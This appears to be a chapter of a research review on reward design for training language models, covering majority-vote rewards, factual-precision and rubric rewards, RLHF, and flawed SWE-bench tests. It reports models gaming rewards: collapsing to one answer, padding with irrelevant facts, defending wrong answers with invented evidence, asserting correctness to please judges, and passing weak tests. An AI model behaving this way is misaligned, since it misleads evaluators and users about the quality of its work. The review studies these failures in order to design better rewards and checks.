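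Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report a case in which a model's accuracy collapsed but its reasoning stayed intact. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper prints two outputs from step 846. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution contains 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other, it derives the correct formula for a problem about a moment of inertia. Both outputs then give 0 as the final answer. Since all of the model's samples agreed on 0, they earned the full reward.

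Two outputs are a small sample, but Rahman and colleagues report that the model had come to give this answer regardless of the question. The reward depended only on the final answer, which was the part that went wrong. Checking the final answer against the reasoning would have exposed the failure, as would comparing the answers to several different questions. Someone who read a single solution without its last line would have thought the model was working well.

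Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems and recorded the share of solutions that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with true labels. Soon after it reached its upper limit, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off. Majority-vote rewards raised accuracy from 7.5 to 22.1 per cent, while true labels raised it to 62.7 per cent. The last figure overstates the benefit of true labels, because the researchers tested the model on the same problems they trained it on, and it could partly memorise the answers.

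These results resemble those of ArbitrageForecaster, which made forecasts more consistent without reliably making them more accurate. But in most of these experiments, majority-vote training first produced a large improvement, which also needs explaining.

### The success of test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known use of the reward is *test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and colleagues proposed in 2025. It trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without giving it the answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. After training, even the average single solution was more accurate than the original model's majority vote. As in the example of the 100 problems, a model that only learned to repeat its most common answers could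 not exceed its original majority-vote accuracy, so training must have changed the most common answer from wrong to right on some problems.

*From the Inside Out* compares voting with true labels more fairly, because both kinds of training used the same questions. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of mathematics problems. The last column is the gain from voting divided by the gain from true labels.

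| Model | Before training | Majority vote | True labels | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 38% |

Voting brought most of the possible gain for three models and well under half for the other two. In some published results, test-time training achieved 109 and 111 per cent of the gain from true labels. Wilson and colleagues point out that these figures overstate its success, because the models given true labels had trained on different problems from those in the test.

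Rahman and colleagues found a similar divide between models. Majority-vote rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in both mathematics and science, but the other models they tried did not keep any gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse at mathematics while its reward went up.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues explain the successes by looking at whole training steps instead of single problems. A step makes a small change to each of the model's parameters, and this list of changes can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Each problem contributes its own arrow, and the model moves along their sum. The *cosine* of the angle between two arrows measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

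Every problem in a batch updates the same parameters, so a wrong label has little effect on how the model answers that particular problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answered it. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimate that the full training step still made right answers more probable on 82 per cent of them.

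The effect extends to problems outside the training set. Of 134 difficult test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, while chance differences between samples would account for about 5. Methods that solve one problem may also help with others, so training with right labels on many problems can correct a wrong answer on another.

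But this only works if the errors from wrong labels do not add up. Suppose a step uses B problems and a share ε of them have a wrong label. Let R be the length of the part of the total error that is at right angles to the true-label update, divided by the length of that update. Wilson and colleagues show that

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1) · ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g]

s_g is the typical length of a problem's arrow under true labels, and s_e is the typical length of the sideways error from a wrong label. ρ_g is the average similarity between two problems' arrows under true labels, and ρ_e is the average similarity between their errors.

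Suppose 30 per cent of labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.022, a value the researchers measured at the start of training for problems whose majority answer was right. If the errors have nothing in common, ρ_e is 0, and R is 0.21 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.04 for one of 10,000. If the errors are as similar to each other as the true arrows are, R is 0.35 for 256 problems and 0.30 for 10,000, and even a larger batch can't bring it below 0.3.

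Measurements on real solutions suggest that majority-vote errors have little in common. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their average similarity was between 0.0002 and 0.0004 at the start, about the same as for random rewards.

The researchers also compared the direction of the majority-vote update with that of the true-label update. Different batches of problems give somewhat different updates even with perfect labels, so the comparison has to correct for this. They split the problems into two halves and calculated

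c = X / √(Y · Z)

where X is the cosine between a majority-vote update on one half and a true-label update on the other, Y is the cosine between two true-label updates, and Z is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, so c is 0.997. It was 1 within the margin of error for all five models tested, from two families.

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues took solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of the true rewards. In one version, they picked the rewards to reverse at random. In the other, they applied the same rule to every problem, removing the reward from the longest correct solutions and giving one to the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives c for the resulting updates.

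| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals left the direction intact. The shared rule pushed the model towards short solutions on every problem, and at 30 per cent the update pointed slightly away from the true one. (Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error.) The random result at 30 per cent was too noisy for a confidence interval, but a short calculation supports it. If each reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value is

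(1 − ε) · r + ε · (1 − r) = (1 − 2ε) · r + ε

Training subtracts the average reward for each problem, which removes the constant term ε. The expected update therefore keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original length, or 40 per cent when ε is 0.3.

In complete training runs, Rahman and colleagues also found that models can tolerate wrong labels. For a share of the problems, they replaced the right answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error a vote makes. With up to 30 per cent of labels replaced, most models did nearly as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent replaced, but Llama models got worse from 50 per cent. Unlike votes, these labels stayed fixed during training.

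### What the explanation leaves open

Wilson and colleagues describe their result as local because it compares single updates from the same starting point. It does not establish that many such updates lead to the same model. In their runs, training with true labels gave higher final accuracy. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of single solutions to the 500 MATH problems by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from true labels. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 solutions rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly made the model give its existing majority answers more often.

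Using 512 problems per step instead of 256 did not close the gap, so the gap probably does not come from noise within single steps. More likely, small errors accumulate from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if each step's error had been in a random direction.

The training runs also covered only one model and 26 steps. Qwen models are a favourable case because earlier research found that they improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. After step 15, the majority-vote model's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose sharply. Wilson and colleagues did not analyse this phase. Shafayat and colleagues' model produced almost random text once it had collapsed, so the rise may have been an early sign of the same failure, but the run was too short to tell.

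### Safeguards

A developer who has some right answers can stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, with answers, to detect the peak. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the model they would have kept was close to the best one on every set. This is the most direct safeguard, but it requires some problems that people can check. Without any right answers, a developer might still treat a sudden jump in both agreement and KL divergence as a warning, because both jumped when accuracy collapsed on DAPO.

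Another option is to take all the votes from the original model before training and use the results as fixed labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this kept training stable and worked about as well as taking new votes during training. Fixed labels differ from problem to problem, so a model that always answers 1 earns a reward only where the label is 1.

Wilson and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about fixed labels. At step 20 of their run, the original model's votes were right on 33 per cent of the problems and the current model's on 35 per cent. Yet the original model's votes produced only 63 per cent of the update that true labels would have given, compared with 98 per cent for the current model's. Both findings can be right, because the old labels mainly shortened the step and changed its direction only a little, which may matter less over a long run than avoiding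 a collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by how often the original model was right or by how strongly its answers agreed. The second method needs no labels. With both selections, accuracy did not collapse during three passes through the problems, and it reached about the level of training with true labels on the full collection. Agreement on these problems soon settled at around 90 per cent, so changing the answers could earn little extra reward. The researchers accept that longer training might still cause a collapse. Training only on easy problems also leaves out the hard ones, for which people are least able to supply answers.

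*From the Inside Out* reduces the influence of problems on which the model gives very few different answers. With this penalty, agreement rose more slowly and settled at a lower level, but average accuracy improved by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points across the five models. The ordinary majority-vote runs had levelled off without collapsing, so there is little evidence on whether the penalty would prevent a collapse.

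Preparing the model before reinforcement learning had a larger effect. Rahman and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then substantially improved the model's mathematics. It failed when the model had seen only the final solutions to the same problems, without the worked reasoning. The researchers think models need reasoning that supports their answers, because otherwise they merely memorise whatever earns the reward. They tested this preparation on only one small model, and only in mathematics.

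Wilson and colleagues mention two further proposals. Co-rewarding uses agreement across reworded versions of a question, which should help when a mistake depends on the wording, but not when a model answers 1 to everything. The other, by Lin and colleagues, is to detect the period in which right answers disappear from a model's samples. Timing matters because training can only reinforce answers that the model still produces. Once every sample contains the same wrong answer, the vote is unanimous and the problem no longer changes the model.

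### When collapse and success are compatible

The successes and collapses may be earlier and later stages of the same process. Wilson and colleagues' run used 256 problems per step for 26 steps, or 6,656 in total. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, and their model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked. The models and settings differ, but by this rough measure, the run in which wrong labels cancelled out ended after about as many problems as the other run took to reach its peak.

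Early in training, mistakes differ from one problem to the next, while correct solutions share methods, so the correct labels have more influence on what the model learns. Suppose the model then starts to answer 1 slightly too often. On some problems, 1 becomes the majority answer, and training on these wrong labels makes the model more likely to answer 1. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, it also answers 1 more often on other problems, and 1 wins more votes. The errors now change the parameters in similar ways, so larger batches no longer average them out. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study measured how similar the errors were during a collapse. If this explanation is correct, that similarity should rise before accuracy falls.

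Training can also stop having any effect before this happens. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the model soon answered each problem the same way nearly every time. Its accuracy stayed high, probably because unanimous votes left nothing more to learn. With thousands of fresh problems, the samples always disagree on some, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to make them agree.

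Success therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes as well as on how long it trains. Voting works well in mathematics because a mistake in one calculation is largely unrelated to a mistake in another. Wilson and colleagues expect it to do worse where the same misconception affects many questions. The council's summaries could be such a case, because a model that habitually leaves out comparison groups will do so for many reports, and its samples for each report will agree.

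## Training experiments that reward several criteria at once

Majority voting requires short final answers that a program can compare. It doesn't suit biographies, because two good biographies of the same person may have no sentences in common. A developer training a model to write biographies could instead reward *factual precision*, the fraction of an answer's claims that are true.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured factual precision with a tool called VeriScore. A language model splits the answer into individual claims, a web search collects evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If F of T claims have support, the precision is F/T.

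The easiest way to raise this score is to say less. Suppose a model can state 5 facts about a person with 98 per cent reliability and another 15 with 60 per cent. If it states all 20, about 13.9 are true and precision is 69.5 per cent. If it states only the 5 most reliable, precision is 98 per cent, but the reader loses about nine true facts. Vague claims are also safer than specific ones, since "he was a lawyer" is harder to get wrong than the year he qualified. Repetition helps too, unless the tool removes duplicates. If an answer has 6 true and 4 false claims, restating the true ones raises its precision from 60 to 75 per cent (12/16).

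### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. Average precision on six test sets rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

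The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to reward relevance and general quality. λ and μ weight the last two terms. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
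|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. This may be partly because the extra 1 in the denominator made the reward favour longer answers. An answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5, while one consisting of 49 true claims scores 0.98. However, the paper's introduction reports much shorter answers from a reward for factuality alone, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the training.

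The answers became less relevant instead. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the reward for detail encouraged this, because a model can easily satisfy both criteria by reciting true facts about something else. The win rate fell to 36.9 per cent even though precision and detail both improved.

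Rewarding relevance as well as precision fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With relevance in the reward, a small weight on detail produced more facts and a slightly lower win rate, while a large weight brought the padding back. Chen and colleagues trained their main model with no weight on detail.

The evidence that the repair works comes from LLM judgments. Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance during training and GPT-4o judged the final answers, so the model did not simply learn to score well with the judge that tested it, though the two judges may share preferences. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which the paper attributes to the cost. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against padding more directly by penalizing length as well as rewarding factuality and general quality.

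### Training on human approval

The relevance term rewards the model when a judge approves of its output. Developers had long rewarded human approval in the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to increase the predicted rating.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, and withheld the right answers from their evaluators. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument, or ten minutes to judge a program. For the questions, the researchers trained one model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general chat preferences. For the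 programming problems, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 on the programs, while correctness hardly improved. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
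|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If evaluators accepted correct programs as often as before, their approval became weaker evidence that a program was correct, multiplying the odds by a factor 38 per cent smaller than before.

The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models had about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages are weak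 evidence about current models or careful reviewers.

### Rubric scores and independent judgements

Later experiments replaced a single rating with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one question. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes it easier to see why an answer scored well, but a model can still learn to raise the score without writing better answers.

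In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same criteria to the same answers.

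Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three other models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of two requirements in the same criterion.

Using a strong judge did not solve the second problem. When the three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric they chose the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

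The weights in the rubrics help to explain this. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, training then improves what the objective includes and worsens what it leaves out. Qualities the rubric includes can also get worse. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that scores for some groups of criteria fell while the total rose.

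The timing of the decline depends on what the independent judge checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians. Both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. If GPT-4o-mini were only too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores could not have moved in opposite directions.

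*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much earlier decline on a stricter measure, which it calls appropriateness. This measure uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 training steps. One trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

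Models can also exploit a judge without adding any medical content. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gain credit by claiming to be correct, much like the empty phrases that raise factuality scores. After 600 steps of one run, all eight answers got full marks for 41.2 per cent of questions, so their rubric scores no longer distinguished them.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two independent LLM judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. They disagreed in science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of comparisons and the other in 90.3 per cent. The evidence that training made answers worse is therefore strongest in medicine.

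### Adding criteria

Adding the missing criteria to the reward did little in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), in which Ryu, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics. With the standard reward, the model's answers became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's in only 3.1 per cent of cases. Adding two criteria, that every part of the answer should be necessary and every claim correct, raised this to 4.3 per cent. Another method, which wrote new criteria at each step from the differences between the current and original models' answers, reached 10.6 per cent.

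This is probably because the new criteria were only a few more items in a long list, so the model could fail them and still gain reward from the others. Ryu and colleagues' own reward, FORK, scores unnecessary and false content separately. It splits the answer into sentences and calculates precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, FORK gives each rubric criterion one point of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it, so four sentences repeating the same advice get a quarter of a point each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold chosen by an LLM. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the weighted share of criteria met, which the paper calls recall.

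| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Rubric with two added criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

With FORK, precision and the win rate rose during training instead of falling. FORK therefore appears to have removed this distortion, not just delayed it, over the three passes through the questions that the researchers tested. The exact win rates are less reliable because they can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A variant of FORK that wrote new precision criteria at every step won 14.3 per cent of comparisons under one set of instructions and 65.2 per cent under another.

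FORK also inherits the rubric's omissions. If a rubric for the care-home report did not mention the comparison homes, a sentence about them would get no credit and would count as unnecessary, so the reward would discourage the sentence that the council officer most needs.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

A reward can also keep a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another. The harmonic mean partly does this, since it lies between the average and the minimum. When Ryu and colleagues replaced it with a plain average of precision and recall, precision rose slightly to 55.3 per cent, but recall fell to 26.2 per cent.

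*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a stricter rule, which sorts a rubric's criteria into groups and gives each group the lowest score among its criteria. A group therefore earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria.

Suppose a group has two equally weighted criteria, a difficult one (recognising an emergency) and an easy one (reminding the patient to drink water). The model meets the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, always giving the reminder raises the expected reward by 0.25, as much as raising the recognition rate to 70 per cent. If the model is rewarded only when it meets both criteria, always giving the reminder adds only 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10, while raising the recognition rate to 70 per cent still adds 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

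The table gives results for Qwen3-4B after medical training. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
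| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which withholds credit for faults such as delaying urgent care. However, letting the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked equally well. The benefit may therefore come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately rather than from the minimum itself.

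Grouping slowed and reduced the decline but did not stop it. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness with ProRubric was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end, compared with 35.9 and 23.8 for the weighted sum. The groups' scores are still added together, so the model can raise its reward by writing more. Putting all the criteria into one group removes this incentive, but then all sampled answers to about two thirds of the questions received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those questions. Appropriateness was no better, at 36.9.

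Shorter answers alone were not a remedy. Halving the maximum length made answers 42 per cent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1.

### Withholding criteria

Yang and colleagues removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets no reward whenever that criterion is removed.

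Removing half the criteria hardly changed the best score but reduced the later decline. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the independent judge fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with all the criteria, and 16.4 points with half of them removed. The advantage lasted through two full passes over the questions, which suggests that removing criteria did more than briefly delay the decline, but the scores still fell. Each condition had only one run, and removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none.

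Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a separate 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50 per cent, and it further improved the independent judge's scores at every model size.

Criteria that are permanently kept out of training can be used to check the model rather than improve it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' criteria revealed a decline that the usual rubric score did not show.

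### Changing the judge

A stronger judge removes some of the distortion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. But judges working without a rubric rated both models' overall quality below the original model's, by 2.26 points for the model trained with the weak judge and 0.95 points for the one trained with the strong judge.

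Each of these runs used a single judge throughout, so they do not show what happens when a developer replaces the judge during training. A new judge might reject tricks that worked only on the old one. But the weak and strong judges made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, with the weak judge making about seven times as many, so tricks that exploit those mistakes could survive a change of judge. Also, no judge that follows the rubric can make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

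A developer can also stop training before the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three independent models, using the rubric, gave their highest scores. The signal can show when a model has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

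## Tests in practical use: software written by AI systems

Tests for software leave less to a judge's opinion than a rubric does. A *unit test* runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. Take a function that is supposed to recognise leap years:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

An AI system asked for a function that identifies leap years might write one that returns True if the year is divisible by 4 and False otherwise. A programmer tests it on three years, and it correctly returns True for 2000 and 2024 and False for 2023. But it also returns True for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

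A correct function must pass all three tests, but passing them is far from sufficient. A function that only checks whether the year is 2000 or 2024 would pass them too. More tests help if they include the right cases. The function described earlier is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a test of 100 random years would miss the error 47 per cent of the time, while a single test of 1900 would find it. A proof checker can confirm a claim about every year, but most software comes with tests and no proof.

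Passing a unit test is necessary for correctness only if the test requires nothing beyond the task. If the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and no name is specified, a test that requires the name `is_leap_year` would reject a correct function called `leap`.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, grades AI systems with tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the method. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project later fixed. The model receives the report and the old code, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The rest, called regression tests, pass on the old code and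 should still pass after the patch if it hasn't broken anything they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests as "necessary but insufficient conditions for patch correctness", but OpenAI's audits suggest that many of them are not necessary conditions either.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair tests in 2024, when it paid engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 of the 500, in which at least six engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks had flaws that could make a correct solution fail. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one particular solution, in 18.8 per cent they checked for functions that the task description did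 not mention, and 5.1 per cent had other faults.

One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the project's own fix introduced, but the task description doesn't give that name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before its solution is tested. Another task came from a fix for three problems in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

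OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with impossible tests are very likely to be in that group. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33 studies and audits of how tests judge patches, points out that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. But if the reviewers were right that 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems were flawed, then at least 82 of the full 500, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier put the share at between 5 and 10 per cent.

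Tests that are too strict can also favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Passing a task like this is better evidence of memory than of skill. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

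OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 (27.4 per cent of all public tasks) as broken. Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and classed 249 (34.1 per cent) as broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two. It counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so the true share could be higher.

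OpenAI did both audits, and its models are scored on these benchmarks, so the company has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. Anyone can check the examples it published, but not the individual judgements behind the percentages.

Tests that are too easy also count as "broken". The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent. A filter that looks for suspicious failures may overlook such tasks, because a wrong patch that passes looks like a success. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that, in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks done with help from the model Claude, tests often barely checked the required function. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both relevant tests supplied one. The post's counts need confirmation because it has one author and relies on a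 model's judgements, but its random sample avoids the selection in OpenAI's audits.

The post also describes a test that requires a wrong answer. A program had an operator meaning "is not one of", which mistakenly worked like "is one of". The benchmark copied its tests from before the developers noticed the mistake, so the test requires False when the program checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. A correct patch therefore fails.

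### Tests that accept faulty code

Researchers have counted false passes on SWE-bench in several ways. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early study of an agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75 per cent of 251 patches were wrong but passed. In a later study of three systems, 7.8 per cent of the patches that passed were wrong. The two percentages have different denominators, so they do not show that the tests improved.

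In the second study, the number of wrong patches found depended on the method. According to Wu and colleagues, the researchers took 877 passing patches and ran all of each project's available tests, not just the ones selected for the benchmark. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8 per cent. They then generated new inputs and compared each patch's behaviour with that of the project's own fix. The behaviour differed for 260 patches. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. The task descriptions often did not specify what the program should do with the new input.

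Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-5 to write tests for lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They also had it invent patches that looked right but were subtly wrong, and wrote tests to catch those. In one task, a program passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The project's fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

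The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or 19.8 per cent. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked systems at the end of 2025. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. The tests for harder tasks were no better, as scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

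These figures depend on the quality of the new tests. Yu and colleagues inspected all of them and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the project's own fix, the same fault that OpenAI had found in the original tests. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8 per cent figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduces it to 15.2 per cent.

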